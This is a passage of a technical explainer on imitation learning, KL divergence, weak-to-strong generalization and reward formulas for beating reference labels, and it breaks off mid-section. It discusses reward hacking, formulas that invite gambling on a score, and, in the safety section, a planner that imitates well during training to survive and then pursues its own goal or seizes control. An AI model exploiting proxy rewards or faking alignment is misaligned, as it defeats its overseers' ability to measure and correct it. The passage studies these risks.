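# Rewarding models for surpassing their reference labels, and how such rewards are exploited

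## Imitation training, reference labels and rewards

AI developers train many models by imitation. They collect answers from experts, ordinary people or a stronger model, and adjust the new model until it produces similar ones. The answer they supply for an input is its *reference label*. Imitation can bring a model close to the standard of its examples, but it rewards only resemblance, so an answer better than the example gets no extra credit. To get past the examples, developers add a *surpassing reward*, which is larger when an answer scores higher than the reference than when their scores are equal. The score is only a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and training can raise it without improving the quality the reference was meant to illustrate.

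*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote it. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for advice before a date at the beach. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates, so this is his first. His summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", adds that he is terrified, and asks what to bring and what to do. In training, that summary is the reference label for his post. The label is slightly poor, because someone who reads only the summary will probably conclude that he has just left a long relationship.

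### Learning from demonstrations and from a teacher

A *policy* is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Imitation learning, as Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, define it, fits a policy to a fixed set of expert actions, and no reward enters into it. The usual method, behavioural cloning, minimises the average of

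−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action a in situation s. This is the *cross-entropy* loss. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the expert's token costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The costs of successive tokens add up, so training on the beach post raises the probability of the man's exact wording, token by token.

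A teacher model can supply more than a finished text. At each position it has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a student model can learn to match all of them. If q is the teacher's distribution, the loss at one position becomes

−Σ q(a) log π(a)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Researchers call this knowledge distillation. The student learns which word the teacher favoured and also which other words would nearly have done. These probabilities are often expensive or impossible to obtain, so developers commonly fine-tune the student on text that the teacher has written, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, point out. The teacher's text is then a reference label like any human one.

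Unlike a reference label, a *reference policy* is a probability distribution over all the outputs a model might produce, such as every summary it might write for the beach post. The teacher can serve as a reference policy, and so can the student as it was before further training.

### KL divergence in both directions

To compare two policies, developers need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*:

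KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change its value, because the average is taken only over outcomes drawn from P.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The teacher gives each of them half the time. The student gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The *forward* KL puts the teacher first:

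KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The *reverse* KL puts the student first:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

Forward KL is larger because the student underuses B, which the teacher uses often. If the student never gave B, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would rise only to 0.693. If instead the teacher never gave B and the student gave it a tenth of the time, forward KL would be only 0.105 and reverse KL would be infinite. Forward KL therefore penalizes a student for leaving out things the teacher does, while reverse KL penalizes it for doing things the teacher would not.

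The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the student is too small or too simple to match the teacher exactly, since an exact match makes both divergences zero. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads over both peaks and puts a good deal of probability in the gap between them, while under reverse KL it concentrates on one peak and leaves out the other.

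Minimising cross-entropy against a fixed teacher is the same as minimising forward KL, because the two differ only by the teacher's own entropy, which no student can reduce. In the two-answer example, the cross-entropy between teacher and student is 1.204. Of that, 0.693 is the teacher's entropy, meaning the unpredictability of its answers, and the remaining 0.511 is the forward KL.

### Fixed teacher outputs and on-policy distillation

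A student trained on finished texts only practises continuing somebody else's good work, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, it reaches a position that the teacher's solution never passed through. Its training contains no guidance for that position, so further mistakes become more likely. Song and Zheng trace this concern to Ross and colleagues, whose 2011 algorithm DAgger had the expert label situations the learner had reached. An imitator with a small error rate ε on the expert's own situations can, in the worst case, accumulate a loss on the order of εT² over T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is on the order of 10, compared with 0.1 if errors added up without compounding.

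*On-policy distillation* carries DAgger's remedy over to language models. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer through and gives its own probability for each token in it, and training shifts the student towards the teacher at every one of those positions. In its cheapest form the signal for a token is

log q(token) − log π(token)

If the student chose a token with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the signal is −1.61 and the token becomes less likely. Averaged over text the student generates, this signal equals the negative reverse KL, which is why the two often go together. Yang, Liu and colleagues use the same identity to rewrite distillation as maximising a reward.

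The direction of the KL and the choice of which model writes the training text are separate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varies them independently, so its on-policy and off-policy runs differ only in which model wrote the text. Most comparisons don't isolate that difference. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) distilled three specialist teachers into one 30-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 0 is the student's score before distillation and 1 is the matching specialist's score, on-policy distillation reached 0.94 and fine-tuning on the teachers' finished outputs reached 0.82. Fine-tuning did worst in software engineering, where it closed 65% of the gap, as expected if errors compound over the long chains of actions those tasks involve. In instruction following, though, the fine-tuned student slightly beat its teacher. Some of the on-policy student's lead may come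 from a richer signal, because it also learned from the teacher's probabilities, while the fine-tuned student had only text.

### Rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers. The model produces an output and receives a score for it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In most language-model training, the model receives one score at the end of the response. What it learns depends on where that score comes from.

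Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that convey a post faithfully to a reader who sees nothing else. No formula computes this *true objective*, so they hired people to compare pairs of summaries and collected some 65,000 comparisons. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The team then trained a *reward model* to predict the labellers' choices. If it scores one summary a point above another, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. This score is a *proxy reward*, the measurable quantity that training uses in place of the true objective. Raising a proxy reward by means that do not serve the true objective is *reward exploitation*, or reward hacking.

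A reward model is most trustworthy on outputs like those it has learned from, and a policy that chases its score will wander away from them. So developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For an output y to an input x, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the proxy reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the weight of the penalty. In the summary experiments π₀ was the model that had learned to imitate the human summaries. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the penalty is β times KL(π ‖ π₀), the reverse direction again. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for including it. It keeps the policy exploring, where otherwise it might collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it stops the policy from producing text too unlike anything the reward model saw in training.

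Suppose a summary has a proxy reward of 1, and training has made it ten times as likely as it was under π₀. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, which leaves a full reward of 0.77. If the summary becomes a thousand times as likely, the penalty is 0.69 and the full reward is 0.31. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two summaries were equally likely under π₀ and their proxy rewards differ by 1, this policy favours the higher-scoring one by about 7 to 1 when β is 0.5. When β is 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so with a small β the proxy reward almost entirely determines which summary the policy produces.

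Developers of leading open models combine all of these methods in 2026. DeepSeek trained separate specialists with reinforcement learning, then merged more than ten of them into a single student. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the company's earlier pipeline. Research notes on Moonshot's *Kimi K3* describe a similar merger of nine reinforcement-learning experts. *GLM-5* (2026) instead uses on-policy distillation to recover skills lost in later training, with earlier checkpoints of the same model as teachers. In *Motif 3* (2026), the merging stage omits both the task rewards and the KL penalty toward a reference policy, so the student learns only from its seven teachers. Reinforcement learning remains important, however. Kimi's October 2026 announcement of K3.1 Pro credits the model's gains to a much larger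 round of joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

### Three roles of a reference

In training, the man's summary of his beach post can serve as a target to copy, a baseline to beat, or evidence of what somebody wanted. These uses differ little in practice unless someone can write a better summary. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences wrote one. Its summary makes clear that this is his first date ever, mentions that he is cycling to the beach, describes him as a bit nervous and excited, and includes a request for tips on what to do and bring.

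Cross-entropy training uses the reference as the target, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the man's own words, including the misleading opening. Any probability it gives to the clearer summary raises the loss.

Stiennon and colleagues used human-written reference summaries as a baseline, measuring each model by how often people preferred its summaries to the references. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences won 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. They also shifted the reward model's scores so that the human summaries averaged zero, which means a positive score marks a summary that the reward model rates above a typical reference. The significance of a win depends on the judge and on the quality of the references. The preference-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for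 length reduced their win rate by about five percentage points, though the larger one still won about 65% of the time. On a separate collection of news articles, the labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, so beating those references proves little.

The man's summary is also evidence of what mattered to him. He gave more than a third of its words to his questions, so he evidently cared about getting advice. The evidence is fallible, since the opening is careless and "terrified" is a strong word for someone who describes himself in the post as "a bit scared". A writer who treated the summary as evidence would fix the opening and keep the questions. Another summary might use all its space on the festival where the couple met, their mutual friends, the bicycle ride and the weather, and leave the questions out. A judge who values coverage might well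 rank that summary above the reference, even though it omits the man's request for tips.

The KL penalty would not necessarily discourage this. It compares a summary's probability under the model in training with its probability under a model that imitates human summaries, and neither probability reflects why people wrote those summaries. If the imitator is already fairly likely to leave out the questions, a summary without them incurs almost no penalty.

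## What pure imitation rewards when a better answer exists

The loss in behavioural cloning depends only on the probability that the model assigns to the reference label. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the man's own summary of his beach post, its loss is 0.69, whether the remaining 0.5 goes to the clearer summary or to one that leaves out his questions.

Training a student to match a whole reference policy doesn't reward it for giving better answers. Suppose a demonstrator gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better one 5% of the time and a worse one 5% of the time. A student that gives the ordinary answer 80% of the time and the better one 15% has a forward KL of 0.051 and a reverse KL of 0.071. If the extra ten points go to the worse answer instead, both figures stay the same. To bring them to zero, the student has to give the worse answer 5% of the time, as the demonstrator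 does. The loss depends only on how often the demonstrator and the student give each answer, so it penalizes extra probability on a better answer as much as on a worse one that the demonstrator gives equally rarely.

A student that can copy the demonstrator perfectly ends up equally good, with the same faults. If it can't, the loss determines which imperfect copy it becomes, and that copy may be far worse than the best the student could do.

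### The block-stacking robot

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. A robot learning from these demonstrations needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. The person wants it to stack the blocks slowly and successfully.

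The person never stacks slowly, so any chance of a slow success makes KL(robot ‖ human) infinite. The best imitator is therefore a robot that always fails, with a KL of log(1/0.05), or 3.00. It also does the same thing as the person 5% of the time, more often than any alternative would.

The infinity might look like a technicality, so let the person stack slowly in 0.1% of trials and quickly in 94.9%. If the robot fails with probability f, then

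KL(robot ‖ human) = f log( f / 0.05 ) + (1 − f) log( (1 − f) / 0.001 )

The robot's reverse KL is lowest, at 2.98, when f/(1 − f) equals 0.05/0.001, or 50, which means that the robot fails about 98% of the time. A robot that always stacks slowly and successfully has a reverse KL of 6.91. Forward KL is always infinite because the robot never stacks quickly, but the part that depends on f is lowest at the same failure rate.

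The quick successes drop out of the calculation, so the robot copies the person's ratio of failures to slow successes. More skilful demonstrations hardly help. If the person failed only 1% of the time and stacked slowly in 0.1% of trials, the robot would fail 91% of the time. The person would do better to demonstrate slow stacking, as in Christiano's "meeting halfway" proposal, where demonstrators work in ways the learner can copy.

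One could instead choose a different measure of distance, in which turning a quick success into a slow one counts as 1 and turning a success into a failure counts as 10. A robot that always fails is then 9.5 from the person, while one that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time is 0.95 away. This measure gives the right behaviour, but only because somebody built into it the judgment that speed matters less than success. Nobody has an equally obvious set of weights for text answers.

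The problem would matter less if advanced systems could copy people exactly. Personal notes by Eli, a commenter on an alignment forum, include an argument that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that a scholar couldn't tell from the master Shuusaku would be harder than building one that beats him. Likewise, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

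### Random and systematic label errors

A model that matches its experts exactly can still beat them if its developers change how they pick its answers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens. If several experts label the same kinds of input, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy is the average of theirs. The expected score from sampling that policy is the experts' average score, so it can never beat the best expert's. For example, a model trained on two experts who score 60 and 80 will score 70 on average.

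A student trained only to imitate a labeller can surpass that labeller by always giving its most likely answer. Suppose the labeller chooses the right answer out of ten 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, so that each wrong answer appears in fewer than 7% of the labels. A student that learns these frequencies and samples from them is right 40% of the time, but if it always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time. This strategy fails when the labeller's errors are systematic. If 60% of the labels carry the same wrong answer, the student that always gives its most likely answer is always wrong, while sampling still gives the right answer 40% of the time.

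Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training small models on transcripts of online games, leaving out players above a rating cap. Models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500 when they nearly always played their most likely move. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if weak players blunder occasionally and in different ways. The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its cap, and the team points to a lack of diversity in its data.

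A model can tolerate more random label errors when they are spread across more classes. With 1,000 classes and evenly spread errors, an ideal classifier keeps its accuracy until about 99.9% of the labels are wrong, according to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). Even at 99%, the correct label is about ten times as common as any particular wrong one. In experiments on handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every clean one, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that networks also tolerated skewed errors, provided the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin.

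People's mistakes are often not independent, because non-experts tend to share misconceptions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined both independent and shared errors, using invented facts that no model could have already learned. In the first experiment, each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but only about 20% when it sampled its answers. When errors are shared, a model can still outperform the experts if they write mostly about what they know, because well-informed experts then supply most of the labels on each topic. A model can also sometimes combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could.

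In the chess and voting cases, the imitation loss is lowest for the average policy, including its mistakes, so it does not reward the improvement. The gain comes from a choice that developers make after training.

### Strong students and weak labels

In 2023 a team at OpenAI asked whether a capable model would copy the mistakes of a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe the experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on these weak labels. To find the larger model's ceiling, they also fine-tuned it on correct labels. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

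PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one image experiment, the teacher classified 56.6% of pictures correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.42.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. PGR was only about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is discouraging for training reward models this way, because their function is to predict such preferences.

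These students beat their labels because they imitated them imperfectly, even though the loss rewarded exact imitation. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero. When the gap between teacher and student was large, students often improved at first and then got worse during the first pass through the data, because they began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

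The team also made the teacher's errors easier to copy by adding a sentence with the teacher's verdict to every prompt, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student far exceeded the accuracy of its labels, as the averaging argument predicts. When they put the errors on the longest prompts, students learned the mistake much faster.

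*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, and for a pretrained model the intended concept may be simpler than that concept plus scattered labeling errors. The model would then still learn errors that follow a simple rule, such as "long prompts are false". *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) surveys other theories, in which differences between how the teacher and student represent the input can let the student correct even systematic errors.

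PGR can overstate the benefit of fine-tuning when the student was already better than its teacher, because it leaves out the student's score before fine-tuning. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a one-billion-parameter teacher scored 43.1% on general-knowledge questions, and the 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, and fine-tuning on correct labels raised it to 81.2%. After fine-tuning on the weak labels, the student's PGR was 83%, compared with 81% before.

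Uzunoğlu and colleagues got better results by discarding labels that were probably wrong. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer was right, then kept only the answers with the highest predicted chance of being correct. The same student reached 80.9% when trained on these answers, nearly as high as with correct labels. In a typical general-knowledge run, 98% of the remaining labels were correct, so imitation mostly rewarded good answers. The method needs correct labels from a related task, and it works less well when the answer format changes, for example from multiple choice to chess moves.

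Anthropic has since given the problem to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a four-billion-parameter student. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who built the agents, conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production, so the 0.97 may reflect one small pair of models more than weak supervision in general.

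### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the loss itself, so that a student could disagree with its labels. Their *auxiliary confidence loss* for a true-or-false question is

L = (1 − α) CE(w, f) + α CE(f̂, f)

Here f is the probability that the student gives to "true", w is the teacher's probability, and CE(target, prediction) is the cross-entropy. The term f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Training with this loss is the same as training towards the blended target (1 − α)w + αf̂. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, which let the weak labels shape the student before its own predictions made up most of the target.

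If the student gives "true" a probability of 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.2, ordinary imitation pulls the student down towards 0.2. With α at 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the student's 0.7 is rounded up to 1, so the blended target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80 and the student moves up. This is an improvement if the statement is true, because the teacher's label was wrong. If the statement is false, training makes the student more confident in its error, and even a teacher probability of 0 would not prevent this, because the target would still be 0.75. Only what the student learns from other examples can then reverse the mistake.

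Without a safeguard, training a student on its own predictions could also lead it to answer "true" to everything. Burns and colleagues prevented this by setting the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as true. This works for balanced datasets with few classes, but they say it is impractical elsewhere.

With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the gain came from the student copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The loss made small students slightly worse and lowered scores on some datasets. When the prompt included the teacher's label, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 4.6%.

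Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight benefit with GPT-2 models, though it used a much smaller α of 0.2. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives some theoretical support for confident students. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which a misleading feature goes with the right answer in most examples but not all, and proposes retraining the student on the examples about which it is most confident. But a student that relies on the misleading feature may be confident because of it, and rewarding that confidence would then entrench the error.

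### The safety case for imitation

Some researchers value pure imitation because it holds a model to its demonstrator. As Christiano puts the attraction, a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". Cohen and Hutter (2025) turn this into an argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
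2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor copy of a human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably copy humans well.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not cause extinction in this way.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. Critics have described ways a system could look like a good copy and still contain something dangerous, and Cohen and Hutter answer six of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argues that a model able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which might conclude that seizing control is the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out, and that nothing connects the simulated planner's decisions to the world in the way that carrying them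 out would require.

Cohen and Hutter's second worry, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a planner inside the model might imitate well during training to survive it, and then pursue its own goal. They answer that such a planner's only useful task in training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates. A constant "yes" would do that just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the model's architecture.

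David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) comes closer to the block-stacking problem. A model that imitates human decisions will probably learn an approximation of human planning. If people plan over a limited period and the model learns to plan without that limit, it might be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reply that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, and that an advanced learner one small edit away from a better explanation will probably make the edit. That seems right when the learner is able to make the edit. Christiano's robot can't, even with ample data, because it can't stack blocks quickly.

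Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid what its demonstrator would avoid. The outcome depends on how the system approximates a target that it can't reach. His robot drops blocks, as people do, but about twenty times as often. For rare and disastrous actions, frequency is most of what matters. If a person takes such an action once in a million decisions, an imitator whose average loss is only 0.01 above the minimum could take it about once in a hundred. The loss doesn't push the imitator towards this worst case, but such a small excess loss doesn't rule it out.

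This objection weakens the slogan more than it weakens Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of very unusual actions that all served one plan, and inexact copying alone seems unlikely to produce that. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover ordinary harms, which require much less.

The guarantee also does not cover a model that is later rewarded for surpassing its reference labels. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained for competence instead of resemblance, and they want regulators to restrict these agents. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty towards an imitator does not reliably restore the guarantee.

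Developers can raise the level that imitation can reach without such a reward by having the model copy a person who uses AI tools. Christiano suggests this for tasks that people do badly unaided, but the copy will still be inexact. In *Against mimicry*, he therefore falls back on maximising either outcomes or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He calls this response "the only one which we really understand at the moment", while hoping to avoid some of the problems of maximisation.

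## Formulas for rewarding a result above the reference

A surpassing reward combines the score s of the student's output with the score s_ref of the reference for the same prompt. Depending on the formula, the student may do best by improving steadily, by taking risks, by no longer improving once it beats the reference, or by going back to copying the reference.

Suppose a student can answer a question in two ways. The safe answer always scores 7. The risky answer commits to a specific guess that is equally likely to be right or wrong. It scores 10 if right and 2 if wrong, so it averages 6. The table shows the average reward for each answer under seven formulas, against a reference that scores 6 and against one that scores 8. The last column shows the reward for repeating the reference.

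| Form | Reward | Safe, s_ref = 6 | Risky, s_ref = 6 | Safe, s_ref = 8 | Risky, s_ref = 8 | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | s − s_ref | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Ratio | s / s_ref | 1.17 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Excess only | max(0, s − s_ref) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win or loss | 1 if s > s_ref, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win probability | σ(s − s_ref) | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
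| Capped excess | min(1.5, max(0, s − s_ref)) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | −abs(s − s_ref) | −1 | −4 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

In the win-probability row, σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It converts a lead in reward-model score into the predicted chance that people would prefer the student's output.

With either reference, the difference and the ratio favour the safe answer, while the excess-only bonus favours the risky one. Win-or-loss, win probability and capped excess favour the safe answer when the reference scores 6 and the risky one when it scores 8. Under the distance penalty, the student gets the highest reward by copying the reference, even when it could give a better answer.

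### Subtracting the reference score

The difference may look like the natural way to reward a student for beating its reference, but it creates exactly the same incentive as the raw score. For a prompt x, the average reward of a policy π is

Σ π(y | x) [ s(x, y) − s_ref(x) ] = Σ π(y | x) s(x, y) − s_ref(x)

because the probabilities sum to one. The last term is the same for every policy, so subtracting it can't change which policy is best.

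Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this conclusion. The best policy still weights each output by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. When r is s − s_ref, every output for a prompt has the same factor exp(−s_ref/β), which cancels in the rescaling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a version for tasks with many steps, where an adjustment called potential shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same constant.

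The proof requires that s_ref not depend on what the student writes. A judge who reads the two answers side by side might score the reference lower when the student's answer is strong, and the cancellation would then fail.

Many training methods also centre the rewards, which cancels out the reference score before it can affect the model. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the method subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Suppose four answers score 7, 10, 2 and 5. Their average is 6, so the centred rewards are 1, 4, −4 and −1. If the developers first subtract a reference score of 8, the rewards become −1, 2, −6 and −3. Their average is now −2, so centring gives 1, 4, −4 and −1 again.

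Developers still have a good reason to subtract a baseline from the reward. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, each sampled output becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. If two answers score 101 and 99, training pushes both up strongly, and the two-point difference emerges only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting 100 leaves +1 and −1. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), citing work by Williams from 1992, notes that such a baseline can reduce the noise in training without biasing it. Reward models make the problem worse because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would leave those comparisons unchanged, so the overall level is arbitrary. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) reports that earlier teams dealt with this by subtracting the score of a human answer or of a sample from the imitation-trained model.

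In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took each answer's reward and subtracted the average score of several answers that the imitation-trained model gave to the same prompt. In human-assisted comparisons on harmlessness, their model beat one trained in the ordinary way 32% of the time, lost 15% and tied the rest. They say the method encourages improvement over the baseline answers, among other benefits. The gain may be real, but the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, so their explanation is wrong if it depends on such a change. Lower noise is a more plausible cause. Their training also divides rewards by a running standard deviation, which the subtraction probably shrinks, and that would make the remaining reward differences count for more against the KL penalty.

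### Giving some prompts more weight

Dividing by s_ref, unlike subtracting it, can change the best policy when there is a KL penalty. The ratio form has the same effect as multiplying β by s_ref. If two answers are one point apart and β is 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 when the reference scores 2, but by only 1.3 when it scores 8. The student therefore learns least on the prompts with the best references. A negative reference score is worse because it reverses the order of the answers. With s_ref at −2, an answer scoring 7 gets a reward of −3.5 and one scoring 10 gets −5. Since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, the ratio makes sense only for scores with a meaningful zero, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

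Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, removes both kinds of adjustment. It replaces each reward in a group with

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that A_i stays the same when all the rewards are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. Rewarding the difference from the reference, the ratio to a positive reference, or the raw score therefore produces identical training under GRPO.

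However, dividing by the standard deviation introduces its own weighting. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the scores are 10 and 2 or 7.1 and 7.0. The student is effectively rewarded for beating another of its own samples, regardless of the margin. This can favour a risky answer with a lower average score. Suppose a safe answer scores 7, and a risky one scores 8 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The risky answer averages only 5.6, but it beats the safe one 60% of the time, so training makes it more likely. In very large groups, the comparison depends on average scores again, so training favours the safe answer.

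Developers sometimes change the weights on purpose. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, studied training that rewards a model if at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They proved that, for right-or-wrong tasks with a KL penalty, this is equivalent to rewarding single attempts and multiplying the reward on each prompt by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

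where p is the success rate that the best policy reaches on that prompt. With k at 4, the multiplier is 0.004 for a problem that the model ends up solving 90% of the time and 2.9 for one that it solves 10% of the time. The team estimates the weights from 30 answers per prompt by the reference policy. On problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, models trained with k above 1 typically gained less on a single attempt than models trained with k at 1, but they did better when they had many attempts. GRPO would have cancelled the multiplier along with every other rescaling, so for GRPO the team applies it after the standardisation.

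### When a gamble pays

The difference form weights gains and losses equally, so only the average score matters. The excess-only bonus includes gains but not losses. Against a reference that scores 6, the risky answer earns 4 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, whether the failure scores 2 or 5.9. The student therefore earns twice as much from the risky answer, even though its average score is a point lower.

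A partial penalty for falling short is enough to remove this incentive in the example. Suppose the reward is the excess minus w times any shortfall. Against the reference that scores 6, the safe answer earns 1 and the risky one earns 2 − 2w. Against the reference that scores 8, they earn −w and 1 − 3w. In both cases the safe answer earns more if w exceeds 0.5. Capping the excess instead works only when the reference is weak. Any cap below 2 makes the safe answer better when s_ref is 6, but when s_ref is 8 the safe answer earns nothing and the risky one still earns a positive reward.

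A win-or-loss reward has the same weakness. A safe answer that scores 7 can never beat a reference that scores 8, while the gamble beats it half the time. Lazear and Rosen (1981) studied the equivalent in workers' pay, contests in which a narrow victory pays the same as an overwhelming one.

The win probability is an S-shaped function of the score. Above the reference, the curve flattens, so a gain in score adds less to the win probability than an equal loss removes, which favors taking less risk. Below the reference, the curve steepens as the score rises, so a risky answer can be worth trying. On the same prompt, a student might take more risks early in training and fewer later, or the reverse if the developers introduce stronger references.

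Taking the logarithm of the win probability removes the incentive to gamble, because the resulting curve keeps flattening as the score rises. Against the reference that scores 8, the safe answer earns −1.31 and the risky one −3.06. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of this kind, with the bar at the 85th percentile of the reference scores, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. The proxy reward still kept rising during training while the model won fewer comparisons, so a formula can discourage gambling on the score without making the score trustworthy.

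### Where the reward for improvement runs out

The difference form never stops rewarding improvement. Going from 10 to 11 earns as much as going from 6 to 7. The other forms behave differently, as these cases with s_ref at 6 show:

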